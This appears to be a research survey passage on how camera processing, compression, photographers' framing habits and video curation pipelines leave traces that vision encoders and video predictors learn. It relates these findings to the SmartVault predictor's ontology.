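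The traces also affected what the encoders treated as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested whether encoders could match a photograph to its partner among other photographs. One encoder almost always found the partner when the non-matching photographs came from a different type of camera than the original, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. It sometimes ranked a photograph of a different scene taken with the same type of camera above a photograph of the same scene taken with the other type.

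### Why the traces stay in

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that JPEG settings become useful to an encoder learning to recognise objects when they correlate with the subject of the picture. In web photographs, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

They measure this association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when two sets of categories are unrelated, to 1, when one determines the other. For each combination of subject and setting, *O* is the number of images and *E* is the number expected if subject and setting were unrelated. These counts give χ² = Σ(*O* − *E*)²/*E*, summed over all combinations. Then *V* = √(χ²/(*n*(*k* − 1))), where *n* is the total number of images and *k* is the number of subjects or of settings, whichever is smaller.

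Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of birds and 100 of kitchens, and 60 of the bird pictures and 40 of the kitchen pictures have high JPEG quality. The four expected counts are all 50 and each actual count differs by 10, so χ² is 8 and *V* is √(8/200), or 0.2. If all the bird pictures had high quality and all the kitchen pictures had low quality, *V* would be 1.

Stojnić and colleagues found a low *V* between JPEG settings and object classes in both ImageNet-1k (0.047), which has 1,000 classes, and the larger ImageNet-21k (0.067). Chance alone would produce a *V* of about 0.03 in a dataset with as many images and classes as ImageNet-1k, and about 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, so part of each figure may be noise unless they corrected for this. They rely only on the comparison between the two datasets, and ImageNet-21k would still have the higher *V* after a correction.

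Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k revealed more about camera and compression than those trained on ImageNet-1k, and compression interfered more with their recognition of objects. Stojnić and colleagues classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours among labelled pictures, once when only pictures of the correct class shared its JPEG setting and once when only pictures of other classes did. They measured the interference as the gap between the two accuracies. But the two groups of encoders also differed in the amount of training data and in some details of training, so this comparison can't show that the association caused the results.

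The controlled experiment is much better evidence. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG settings, from 11 quality levels and two colour resolutions, and assigned one at random to each ImageNet-1k class. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise, so *V* roughly equals *p*. They trained a new network for each value of *p*.

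When *p* was 0, a probe recovered the JPEG setting barely better than chance. It did better on a network trained with the original ImageNet files, so even the weak association in those files seems to have an effect. As *p* rose, probes could recover more information about compression, and also about resizing, camera maker and aperture, which nobody had manipulated. At high values of *p*, the networks became worse at recognising objects in ordinary test pictures but better on test pictures with the same link between class and compression. When *p* was 100%, the network's output almost completely mixed up two example classes and separated their pictures by JPEG setting instead.

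A compression setting can match a dataset's labels perfectly by accident. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, reports that in one test collection all the real photographs had one JPEG quantisation table and all the synthetic images had another, so the file header alone was enough to tell them apart.

Stojnić and colleagues also tested camera settings, using about 40 million captioned web pictures from the Re-LAION collection that still had their camera data. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each. In a random sample, the association between topic and camera settings (*V*) was 0.255. Keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings raised it to 0.396, and evening out the topics within each combination lowered it to 0.166. The type of camera interfered most with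 encoders trained on the strongly associated set, which were also the worst at recognising objects. Encoders trained on the weakly associated set were the best at this. The probes for camera settings gave less clear results. Changing the association also changed the mix of topics somewhat, so this test isolates the effect of the association less well than the one with JPEG settings.

Developers can reduce the effect with augmentations, which are random changes to the training pictures. The most effective combination was to vary the colours, turn some pictures grey and blur some. Another method adds a layer to the finished network and trains it to hide JPEG settings from a classifier that tries to recover them. For a network trained on the original ImageNet-1k, the results were as follows:

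| Method | JPEG setting recovered (chance 17%) | Camera maker recovered (chance 11%) | Objects recognised | Distraction by JPEG (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 |
| Augmentations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 |

The DINO models already use such augmentations, which probably helps explain why they reveal less, but they still carry some of the traces. They are trained to match different views of the same picture, and Stojnić and colleagues note that this is easier because the views share a camera and a compression setting.

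### Do these choices carry concepts?

These experiments strongly support the weak form of the objection for still images. None of them involved training a video predictor. But a predictor has to reproduce the camera's effects as well as the scene, so its training favors keeping traces of the camera more than the training of an encoder whose augmentations reward ignoring them.

The strong form of the claim has much less support. Most of the processing applies the same arithmetic to whatever is in front of the lens, so a diamond and a carpet go through the same Bayer mosaic and the same 8 by 8 blocks. The choices behind that processing reflect human vision, with its three types of cone cell and poor colour acuity, and what manufacturers thought would sell. Engineers make different choices for instruments that nobody looks through, such as satellites with infrared channels or particle detectors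 with automatic triggers, but those choices don't contain a concept of a diamond either.

Matching the data to human senses may still bring a predictor's ontology somewhat closer to ours. A model trained on infrared images could learn to distinguish surfaces that look identical to people, which a model trained on ordinary video can't do. But the same input doesn't guarantee the same concepts, as the Game of Life example from Christiano and colleagues shows.

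Phone cameras are a partial exception. Delbracio and colleagues mention that some cameras treat skin tones separately, and that most smartphones can artificially blur the background to imitate a larger camera. To do this, the software has to separate the subject from the background, which is a distinction people care about. The processing therefore builds a human concept into the data, but only in pictures with the effect switched on.

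The traces that networks have been shown to learn have little to do with everyday human concepts. They include a patch's distance from the centre of the lens and the alignment of two invisible grids. A predictor with variables for these traces would have an ontology less like ours, even though people designed the cameras and file formats. In the SmartVault, the picture on the thief's screen has probably been through one camera and one round of compression before the vault's camera films it. That could leave a pattern that the owners can't see, and a predictor might represent the screen using a variable for that pattern, which the owners would have no word for.

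## What do camera placement, framing and filming habits build in?

A camera processes every subject the same way, but a person chooses what to photograph and how to frame it. People usually choose one thing, put it near the middle, hold the camera level at about eye height, and press the button when something happens. Researchers call the resulting regularities in images photographer bias. Lao's centred object is an example.

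Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, trace the habit of centring objects partly to the human eye. Only a small area of the retina sees fine detail, so people turn their eyes to centre whatever interests them. People also find centred pictures more pleasing.

Framing habits can make a dataset very uniform. Almost every picture in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier category is a centred close-up of the dog's face, according to *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018). Random glimpses of terriers would include many more backs and tails. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a paper about judging which way objects face, reports that the viewpoints in an earlier collection, ImageNet3D, cluster around the "equator", where the camera is level with the object. Models trained on a wider range of viewpoints do considerably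 worse on ImageNet3D, because models that assume the usual angle score better on it.

### How central and how large

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured bias in the position and size of objects in ImageNet, using the boxes that annotators drew around them. An object's centre score is 1 − max(|Δ*x*|, |Δ*y*|), where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the horizontal and vertical distances from the middle of the picture to the middle of the box. If these are fractions of the picture's width and height, an object a quarter of the width to the right of the middle and a tenth of the height above it scores 0.75. The size score is the area of the box divided by the area of the picture. They averaged both scores over each category. Most categories were highly centred, and the objects filled about half the picture on average. Volleyballs were the least centred and balance beams the smallest.

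They then tested what happens when a picture breaks the habit. They cut out each object along its box, used software to fill the hole with plausible background, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes. It went either in the centre or in the top right corner, on its own background or on one from another category. A standard network, ResNet-50, recognised 80.2% of the original pictures. Its accuracy on the altered ones was as follows:

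| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Shrinking the object reduced the network's accuracy far more than moving it did. A smaller object has fewer pixels and so less detail, which explains some of that loss regardless of how photographers frame their pictures. But when Fatima and colleagues trained the network further on equal numbers of every object size, position and background type, its accuracy on the smallest objects on their own backgrounds rose to 62.3% in the centre and 60.8% in the corner. The gap between centre and corner fell from 9 percentage points to 1.5, so most of the original gap came from the pictures the network had learned from.

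Szabó and Horváth report a much bigger effect of position. They shifted 100 ImageNet pictures sideways or vertically until the object touched the edge, wrapping whatever left the frame around to the opposite side. The accuracy of three standard networks fell from 71–75% to 3–7%, which is hard to reconcile with the modest losses in the corner test. A hundred pictures is a small sample, and the shift leaves a visible seam, although they point out that smaller shifts produced the same seam and did little harm.

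Retraining with shifted pictures brought the networks back to between 61% and 66%. Changing the networks instead of the training pictures worked at least as well. When Szabó and Horváth made opposite edges of the image adjoin inside the network, they got between 65% and 68%. The harm from the centring habit therefore depends on a network's design as well as its data.

### When framing does the work of a label

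Centring can also help a network learn, most clearly in contrastive learning, a family of self-supervised methods. The developer cuts two random crops from each picture and trains the network to give them similar outputs, while keeping them different from crops of other pictures. The loss for one crop is

−log [ e^(*s*⁺/*τ*) / (e^(*s*⁺/*τ*) + Σ e^(*s*⁻/*τ*)) ]

where *s*⁺ is the similarity between the outputs for the two crops of the same picture, each *s*⁻ is the similarity to a crop of some other picture, and *τ* is a constant, often 0.2. Suppose there is only one other picture. If *s*⁺ is 0.9 and *s*⁻ is 0.1, the loss is 0.02. If the two similarities are equal, it is 0.69.

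If a photographer centres a terrier so that it fills half the frame, one crop might contain an ear and another the chest. The loss pushes the network to treat the two crops as the same thing, which is correct because they show the same dog. A human label of "terrier" on both crops would have given the network the same information. In a photograph of a living room, the loss would also push the network to treat a crop of a couch and a crop of a refrigerator as the same thing.

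Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether the method depends on centred objects. They trained the same contrastive method on three sets of similar size:

- about 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes from a collection called COCO,
- 118,000 single objects cut out of COCO along boxes drawn by annotators,
- a random tenth of ImageNet.

They then trained a probe on each network's output and tested it on pictures from another collection, Pascal, cropped to one object each. The network trained on cut-out objects scored 75.3 out of 100, the ImageNet one 73.9 and the one trained on whole scenes 71.9. On uncropped Pascal pictures, the scene-trained network scored highest at 64.4, followed by the ImageNet network at 62.3 and the cut-out network at 59.6. Purushwalkam and Gupta suggest that a probe can often guess an object in the uncropped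 pictures from its surroundings.

The network trained on cut-outs might have scored higher on the first test only because the test pictures were cut-outs too. Another test therefore used uncropped pictures that contained a table or a chair but not both. The same network still scored higher, but only by 74.9 to 73.6.

Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, argue that contrastive learning does not need centred objects. They found that at the usual settings two crops of a picture nearly always overlap, so different objects in it, such as a couch and a refrigerator, rarely end up as a pair. When they forced the crops to overlap less, the network's usefulness for other tasks hardly changed. They think this is because any two patches of one photograph share its lighting, colours and viewpoint.

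They also compared networks trained on 118,000 pictures from COCO or ImageNet. In probe tests, each network did better on the kind of picture it had learned from. The ImageNet network scored higher on pets (68.9% against 62.6%), and the COCO network scored higher on Pascal scenes (80.9 against 75.8). But when they trained the whole network further on tasks such as outlining objects, the COCO network, which had learned from scenes, did as well or slightly better. Framing seems to affect what a probe can read from a network more than what the network can be adapted to do.

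Later methods reduce the dependence on framing but do not remove it. Van Gansbeke and colleagues matched several small crops to one large view that contains them, which raised the COCO-trained network's score on Pascal from 76.1 to 82.1. In *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained several newer methods on 241,000 pictures from each of four sources. DINO and a related method, iBOT, did much worse when they learned from crowded scenes than from ImageNet. Networks that were better at picking out objects also tended to be better at robot tasks (correlation 0.72).

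Wen and colleagues' own method groups the patches of a picture into candidate objects and then contrasts those groups instead of random crops. It did better than the earlier methods whether or not the objects were centred. It still relies on the human assumption that a scene consists of separate objects, but that assumption now comes from the training method instead of from photographers.

The SmartVault's predictor doesn't match crops, so a centred object wouldn't act as a label for it in the same way. The most similar method in Wen and colleagues' comparison, the masked autoencoder, learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture. It also did worse at robot manipulation after training on crowded scenes, but the comparison doesn't show why.

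Movement can have the same effect as framing. Purushwalkam and Gupta used software to track regions through a video and paired views of the same region at different times. This raised the score on single objects from 70.9 to 75.9, about the same as with hand-marked tracks. The clips came from a collection made to test object-tracking software, so someone had already chosen videos with an object worth following.

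### Which way is up

Another self-supervised task, rotation prediction, depends on people taking and storing photographs upright. The developer rotates each picture by a known angle and trains the network to predict that angle. To do this, the network has to learn regularities such as heads being above feet and sky being above ground. Gravity produces these regularities, but the network could not learn them this way if photographs were not usually upright, because it could not distinguish the developer's rotation from the camera's.

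Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to avoid the usual photographic habits in *ObjectNet*, a test set with random backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. When it came out in 2019, object detectors did 40 to 45% worse on it than on other tests. Because *ObjectNet* changed all three factors at once, the overall drop doesn't show how much was due to viewpoint.

*A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) notes that ObjectNet consists of indoor objects that many people own and can move, and that are neither very large nor very small. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) found that the objects are also strongly centred, partly because people photographed them on phones with long, narrow frames. A model can therefore improve its score by zooming in on the middle of the image, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual poses.

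Researchers still use ObjectNet to test robustness, for example in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), but the drop of 40 to 45% applies to detectors from 2019. *4MT-VLM* (2026) isolates viewpoint better by testing whether vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can recognise a place from a new angle. When the viewpoint turned by 45° or more, none of the fourteen open-weight models tested scored above 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models did better from the original angle but no better from the others. This shows that the models depend on viewpoint, but it doesn't show that photographers' habits are the cause.

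### Forwards or backwards

Video also reflects filming habits of timing and movement. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. The task needs no human labels, because a developer can reverse any clip. The network received only optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Wei and colleagues knew that networks could solve such tasks using unintended clues, as with the colour fringes, so they looked for clues that came from how the videos were made rather than from the events in them.

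Wei and colleagues first tested whether a network could tell forward from backward play in UCF101, a collection of short videos of human actions. The network was right 98% of the time. But about 46% of the videos had black borders, and compression had left faint patterns in those borders that differed between forward and backward play. When the researchers made the borders completely black, accuracy fell to 90%.

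They then looked at the clips the network was most confident about and grouped them by what it had detected. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. Camera operators evidently make these moves more often than the opposite ones, so the network could use them to tell which direction a video was playing. On a subset of videos that software could stabilise well, accuracy was 88% before stabilisation and 75% after. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so stabilisation removed about a third of the network's advantage over guessing (13 of 38 percentage points).

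Compression could also reveal whether a video is playing forwards or backwards, because H.264, a common video format, often predicts later frames from earlier ones. Wei and colleagues collected 16,900 shots from the website Vimeo that had never been compressed with H.264. They compressed one copy forwards and another backwards, then trained and tested networks on every combination of the three versions. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 59%, so H.264 made no difference. These networks received only motion as input, and a network given the pixels might still detect traces of compression.

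Physics alone can also reveal whether a video is playing forward or backward. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and colleagues simulated 15,000 clips of billiards, which had no camera operator. When the balls lost no energy, the network was right 50% of the time, because such a game looks equally plausible in reverse. With friction it was right 97% of the time, and with energy lost in collisions it was right 95% of the time. A network trained only on the simulations correctly judged about 85% of 167 shots from real tournaments.

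Wei and colleagues also trained networks on much larger collections after removing borders and camera motion. On 147,000 clips from Flickr, the network told forward from backward playback with 81% accuracy, the same as people. Its predictions had high confidence for clips of people walking and water falling. On another collection, confidence was low for clips of people playing the ukulele, which looks much the same in both directions.

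Vision-language models were still poor in 2025 at telling whether a video was playing forward or backward. Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, tested them on 212 clips that people find easy to judge, played both ways. The best model was right 61.1% of the time and people 89.2%. Many models nearly always answered "forward", and GPT-4o did so for 87% of clips. People also lean towards "forward". In the earlier study that supplied the clips, participants misjudged 39% of reversed videos and only 9% of forward ones.

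In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that some video encoders capture the direction of time, but that this information gets lost on the way to the language model. V-JEPA, which learns from unlabeled video by predicting hidden parts, is closer to the SmartVault's predictor than most encoders. A probe on its frozen output scored 88.8% on the same test, almost as high as people. Probes on encoders that mainly process frames one at a time did no better than guessing. Han and colleagues then built a video-language model that preserved the order of the frames and trained it on the task, where it reached 98.1%.

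Some of that last result may come from filming habits, because the model trained partly on the collection the test clips came from. The V-JEPA probe trained on a different collection, so it could only have used habits common to both. Han and colleagues don't describe stabilising the clips or removing borders, so their figures don't separate physics from camera work the way the UCF101 experiment does.

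### Things worth showing

Framing comes closer than sensor design to encoding an ontology, a division of the world into objects and events, because it depends on what is in front of the camera. Photographers single out a terrier rather than the patch of lawn beside it, and they take the picture when the dog catches the ball. A model that picks up these patterns learns roughly which objects and events people find worth showing.

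Framing only partly shows what the photographer meant to capture. A photo with a cup in the centre could be of the cup, the cup and saucer, or breakfast. Framing also doesn't show which objects belong to the same category. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent the ear and chest of one terrier similarly, but to represent two different terriers differently because they are in different pictures. When Purushwalkam and Gupta measured how consistently networks respond to different members of a category, the contrastive network scored 62.5 and one trained with labels scored 66.1.

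Hand-held video gives a stronger argument that framing could affect a predictor's ontology. Someone filming a football match swings the camera towards the player with the ball. A predictor has to anticipate that swing to get the next frames right, and a variable for what the operator is interested in would help. But there is little evidence that networks learn such a variable. The network in the UCF101 experiment learned to use tilts and zooms, which it could do without representing what the operator was pointing the camera at.

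The SmartVault's owners aimed its camera at the diamond, and the camera presumably stays where they put it. The surface under the diamond and the wall behind it are then also in the same place in every frame, so the framing has no pattern across frames that singles out the diamond. A predictor trained only on this footage would learn much less from framing than one that had first trained on millions of hand-held videos.

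## How are the videos for large training sets chosen?

Developers who train a predictor on millions of videos usually start with footage that other people have put online, and discard most of it. They filter, deduplicate and rebalance the footage to turn it into a training set, a process they call curation. The developers choose rules and thresholds for software to apply to billions of clips, and hardly anyone watches the videos.

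### From 35 million hours to 200 million clips

The chip company NVIDIA describes one of these pipelines in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). The pipeline supplied the training data for Cosmos-Predict2.5, a model that generates video from a text description, an image or earlier footage. NVIDIA built the model to help train and test robots and self-driving cars. For the training data, NVIDIA started with more than 200 million videos, or 35 million hours, from internet platforms and private collections.

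Software first split each video wherever one shot cut to another, converted the pieces to a common format and cropped off any black borders. (Borders like these helped the network of Wei and colleagues tell whether a clip was playing backwards.) It dropped pieces shorter than five seconds. That left over 6 billion clips, and each of them had to pass these tests, in this order:

| Test | What it checks | Human judgement behind it |
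|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | How good the clip looks | What is attractive |
| Motion | How much movement there is | How much should happen in a useful clip |
| Overlaid text | Subtitles, titles and other writing on the picture | Added writing is not part of the scene |
| Distortion | Technical flaws in the picture | What a good recording looks like |
| Semantic artefacts | Videos inside videos, bad transitions | What counts as one continuous scene |
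| Vision-language model | A set of other unwanted features | Whatever the developers decided to look for |
| Content type | Video games, cartoons, animations, synthetic patterns | What counts as physically realistic |

A clip has to pass all the tests, so their order affects how much computing is needed but not which clips are kept. NVIDIA runs the vision-language model after the other quality filters because it needs more computing power. About 200 million clips passed. NVIDIA says it kept about 4%, although 200 million out of 6 billion is closer to 3%. The pipeline for the previous version of the model kept 30%.

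Some of these steps remove some human influence from the footage by taking out cuts and subtitles, which editors added, and cartoons, which animators drew. The remaining clips are closer to unedited camera recordings, but they still reflect people's decisions about what to remove.

Models that produce aesthetic scores generally learn from pictures that people have rated, so filtering videos by these scores probably favours whatever the raters liked.

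Filters like these could also affect what a predictor for the SmartVault learns. A camera pointed at a diamond mostly records a still scene, so a motion filter that drops static clips would remove nearly all of its footage. The test for videos inside videos might also remove clips in which a screen fills much of the picture, as it does in the thief's trick. The remaining clips could then give a predictor few examples of screens in front of cameras before it is used on the SmartVault. As with the film crew that never works in winter, the selection would change the model's ontology without passing on a human concept.

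Excluding games and cartoons depends more directly on a human theory, because someone needs an idea of how things fall, break and collide to call a clip unrealistic. But things in the remaining clips fall because of gravity, whatever the developers believe about it.

A vision-language model then captioned every five seconds of the surviving clips, with instructions to emphasise the main object and its motion. Cosmos-Predict2.5 trains on these captions as well as the video, so any human-like concepts it has could come from the captions.

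Next, software grouped similar clips and, where several showed much the same thing, kept only the one with the highest resolution. As a result, the number of clips of an event doesn't match how often it happens, or even how often people film it. Finally, a classifier sorted the clips into 26 types of content, which lets developers control how much of each type the model gets.

NVIDIA collected extra footage in five areas: robotics, driving, workplaces such as warehouses and factories, human movement, and physics. The rules for this footage are much more specific. For example, a clip of human movement qualifies only if people appear in more than 40% of its frames, no frame shows more than eight people, and at least one person fills 3% or more of the picture. NVIDIA sped up videos of slow robots to make the pace of action consistent, which also speeds up everything else that moves in them.

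For physics, the developers drew up a taxonomy of phenomena that a camera can record, in fields such as classical mechanics and fluid mechanics. They then looked for videos of those phenomena, such as glass shattering, balls colliding and water flowing. The taxonomy follows how physicists divide their subject, and it influences the model through the choice of clips and through captions that describe the physical process.

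NVIDIA changed several of these judgements for its next major release, described in *Cosmos 3* (2026). It started with 3 billion videos and kept 347.7 million clips, which it sorted into 47 categories. Software checked each clip for about 100 possible flaws. The pipeline rejected clips with split screens, rotated pictures or static footage. It only tagged clips with motion blur, compression noise or overlaid text, though the earlier pipeline had filtered out overlaid text. In the resulting data, 97.3% of the clips are in the 16:9 widescreen format.

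For a later stage of training, NVIDIA added computer-generated scenes of colliding objects, robots, traffic and warehouses, because the real footage used to train the model had included too little of them. The earlier pipeline had excluded video games as unrealistic. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, November 2026) describes three interactive simulators made from a Cosmos 3 model, so the simulators build on the same choice of footage.

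### Choosing videos by resemblance

Meta's V-JEPA 2 does its main training without captions or labels, by predicting its encoder's output for the hidden parts of a video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it on 22 million videos and images. About 19 million of these came from a large collection of YouTube videos, which the researchers filtered by how closely the scenes resembled videos in four smaller collections.

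People had assembled those four collections to study human actions. Kinetics covers a wide range of activities, Something-Something v2 shows people handling everyday objects, COIN consists of instructional videos, and EPIC-KITCHENS shows people cooking. The selection worked as follows:

1. Software split the YouTube videos into scenes and dropped any shorter than four seconds, which left 316 million.
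2. A DINOv2 encoder turned the middle frame of each scene into a list of numbers. Software then grouped the scenes into 1.5 million clusters with similar numbers.
3. Software assigned every video in the four target collections to its nearest cluster, and kept only the clusters that received at least one. About 210,000 clusters remained, or 14% of them, with 115 million scenes.
4. Each remaining cluster got a weight, which determined how often the model would see scenes from it.

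The weight of cluster *c* is

*w*(*c*) = Σ *w*(*d*) × *N*(*d*, *c*)/*N*(*d*)

where the sum runs over the four target collections, *w*(*d*) is the weight of collection *d*, *N*(*d*) is the number of videos in it, and *N*(*d*, *c*) is the number of those that landed in the cluster. Assran and colleagues gave Kinetics a weight of 0.7 and EPIC-KITCHENS a weight of 0.05. A cluster that attracts 1% of the Kinetics videos and nothing else therefore gets a weight of 0.007. One that attracts 1% of the kitchen videos gets 0.0005, so the model sees it a fourteenth as often.

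Human concepts guide this selection even though the model never receives a label. People chose which activities Kinetics includes, and a YouTube scene is in the training set because its middle frame looks like a frame from one of the four collections. A scene that resembles nothing in them cannot be selected, however common it is in the world.

To measure the benefit, Assran and colleagues trained one model on the unfiltered YouTube scenes and another on the selected ones, then compared them using probes that sort videos and pictures into categories. Selection raised average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. They also reported separate scores for four of the tests, at two model sizes:

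| Test | Did the collection guide the selection? | Smaller model, unfiltered → selected | Larger model, unfiltered → selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | Yes | 83.2% → 86.5% | 86.4% → 88.4% |
| Something-Something v2 | Yes | 70.9% → 73.1% | 73.6% → 74.8% |
| Kinetics-400 | Yes | 82.9% → 84.6% | 85.1% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet | No | 80.6% → 80.8% | 81.8% → 81.7% |

The test videos were not in the training data, but three of the tests use the same categories that had guided the selection. Scores rose on all three and hardly changed on ImageNet, which also differs from the other tests because it uses still pictures. The selection seems to have made the model better at the human categories it targeted, but there is little sign that it made the model's concepts more human in general. The tests use probes trained on human labels, so they would also miss any concepts that people have no names for.

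The gains from the selection are also small compared with what the models could do without it. The smaller model scored 83.2% on COIN after training on unfiltered scenes, so most of its ability to tell human activities apart must have come from the YouTube videos themselves, which people had chosen to film and upload.

Filtering did not always help. When Assran and colleagues added pictures and hand-picked videos to the training set, filtering the YouTube scenes lowered the smaller model's score on Something-Something v2 from 73.3% to 72.8%. The larger model did better with the filtered scenes on all four tests, and in a longer training run it stopped improving when the scenes were unfiltered.

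Developers still use this method. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) also used retrieval to expand its training set, which has about 145 million images and 24 million videos, and again used public datasets as "reference distributions".

### Training on the rejects

A developer who filters out a clip rarely finds out what a model would have learned from it. In an experiment for *VidaForge* (2026), which presents open tools for studying video curation, researchers trained models on the rejected clips as well as the accepted ones. They split 200,000 videos into 716,000 clips and scored each clip from 0 to 1 on four measures. To pass, a clip had to score at least 0.9 for exposure and contrast, 0.1 for motion, 0.1 for aesthetics, and 0.5 for freedom from visible text. After software removed near-duplicates, 352,000 clips had passed and 364,000 had failed.

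The researchers made four training sets from these clips:

- Selected: about 290,000 clips that passed, each used twice
- Rejected: about 290,000 clips that failed, each used twice
- Random: about 290,000 clips, half from each group, each used twice
- Mixed: about 580,000 clips, half from each group, each used once

Every model therefore processed the same number of clips in total. The researchers trained two kinds of model from scratch, three times on each set. One was Wan 2.1, which generates video from text, and the other was V-JEPA 2. They judged Wan with VBench, a set of automatic tests for generated video, and V-JEPA 2 with probes for human actions. The scores below are averages over three runs with their standard deviations, except for Kinetics-400, which they tested on one run per set:

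| Training set | VBench quality (Wan) | VBench semantic (Wan) | VBench total (Wan) | Something-Something v2 (V-JEPA 2) | Kinetics-400 (V-JEPA 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 71.65 ± 0.74 | 16.60 ± 1.25 | 60.64 ± 0.83 | 16.256% ± 0.153 | 27.218% |
| Selected | 70.61 ± 0.51 | 16.28 ± 0.81 | 59.74 ± 0.55 | 15.712% ± 0.382 | 26.880% |
| Random | 70.25 ± 0.80 | 16.43 ± 0.76 | 59.48 ± 0.67 | 15.311% ± 0.194 | 25.519% |
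| Rejected | 70.25 ± 1.19 | 16.08 ± 0.89 | 59.42 ± 1.06 | 15.099% ± 0.338 | 25.776% |

Mixed came first on every measure and beat Selected by 16.3% to 15.7% on Something-Something v2. This doesn't show that filtering does harm, because Mixed also had twice as many distinct clips. Random, which had the same proportions as Mixed but half as many clips, scored 0.9 percentage points lower than Mixed on that test. The greater variety of clips therefore seems to explain why Mixed did so well.

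Selected and Random contain the same number of clips, so comparing them is the fair test of the filters. Selected scored 0.4 points higher on Something-Something v2 and 0.3 higher on the VBench total. With three runs each, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.25 and 0.5, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The V-JEPA 2 models trained on rejected clips scored only 0.6 points lower on Something-Something v2 than those trained on selected clips. If filters for beauty, motion and clean pictures were an important source of human concepts, the gap should have been larger. But these models were at a very early stage of training (the finished V-JEPA 2 scores 77.3% on the same test), and the gap could widen later. All the clips also came from one existing collection, so people had already selected even the rejected clips once.

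Ranking the training sets by prediction error on held-out clips gave a different order. Wan had the lowest error after training on Selected, while V-JEPA 2 had its lowest after training on Rejected, the set that had given it the lowest average score on Something-Something v2. The V-JEPA 2 errors are hard to compare because each model predicts the output of its own encoder, and some encoders' output may be easier to predict. Still, the result is a reason for caution with the SmartVault, because a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a model's internal variables fit human categories better.

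### Guessing which collection a picture came from

If each way of selecting data leaves traces, a classifier should be able to tell collections apart. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested this in 2011 with a game they called "Name That Dataset", in which they trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 image collections a picture came from. It did far better than guessing. They attributed this to differences in what the collections showed and how photographers had framed their subjects.

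Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with larger and more varied collections. Their network, which did far better than human experts, had to distinguish YFCC (photographs from Flickr) from CC and DataComp (captioned pictures from the wider web). As a check, they split YFCC at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It did no better than guessing on new pictures, as expected if the parts don't differ systematically.

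They also trained a masked autoencoder to fill in hidden parts of pictures from all three collections, without labels showing which collection each picture came from. A probe on its frozen features identified the collection 78.4% of the time, but a probe on a masked autoencoder trained only on ImageNet also reached 76.2%. General visual features are apparently enough for most of the task, so the high score doesn't mean that the model has a variable for whether a picture came from Flickr.

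To find out what gives a collection away, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, reduced the pictures to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each version:

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Type of thing at each pixel, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
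| Long written captions | 66.1% |
| Short written captions | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Average colour of the picture | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

Average colour helps identify the collection partly because the Flickr photographs are darker. The captions, written by a vision-language model, are better evidence that the collections differ in content, because the network had to name the collection from the words alone.

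Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute much of the accuracy on whole pictures to traces of resizing. To test this, they shrank every picture to half the usual width and height, then enlarged it again. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. In another test, they shrank each picture, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained on what was left were right 88–89% of the time, more often than networks trained on the pictures themselves. This second test is less convincing than it looks, because the subtraction also leaves the fine edges of objects, and networks reached 73% accuracy from outlines alone in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

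Resizing can hardly explain the result with captions, which Saleknia and Sabokrou did not retest. Their own grouping of pictures by content matched the right collection 47% of the time. They describe this as close to chance, but guessing would be right 33% of the time. They found clear themes among the correctly matched pictures. CC had many people, indoor scenes and clothes, DataComp had product photographs, and YFCC had landscapes, streets and vehicles. Zeng and colleagues had reported similar themes, especially the outdoor scenes in YFCC and the plain backgrounds in DataComp. So the two papers disagree mainly about how large the differences in content are.

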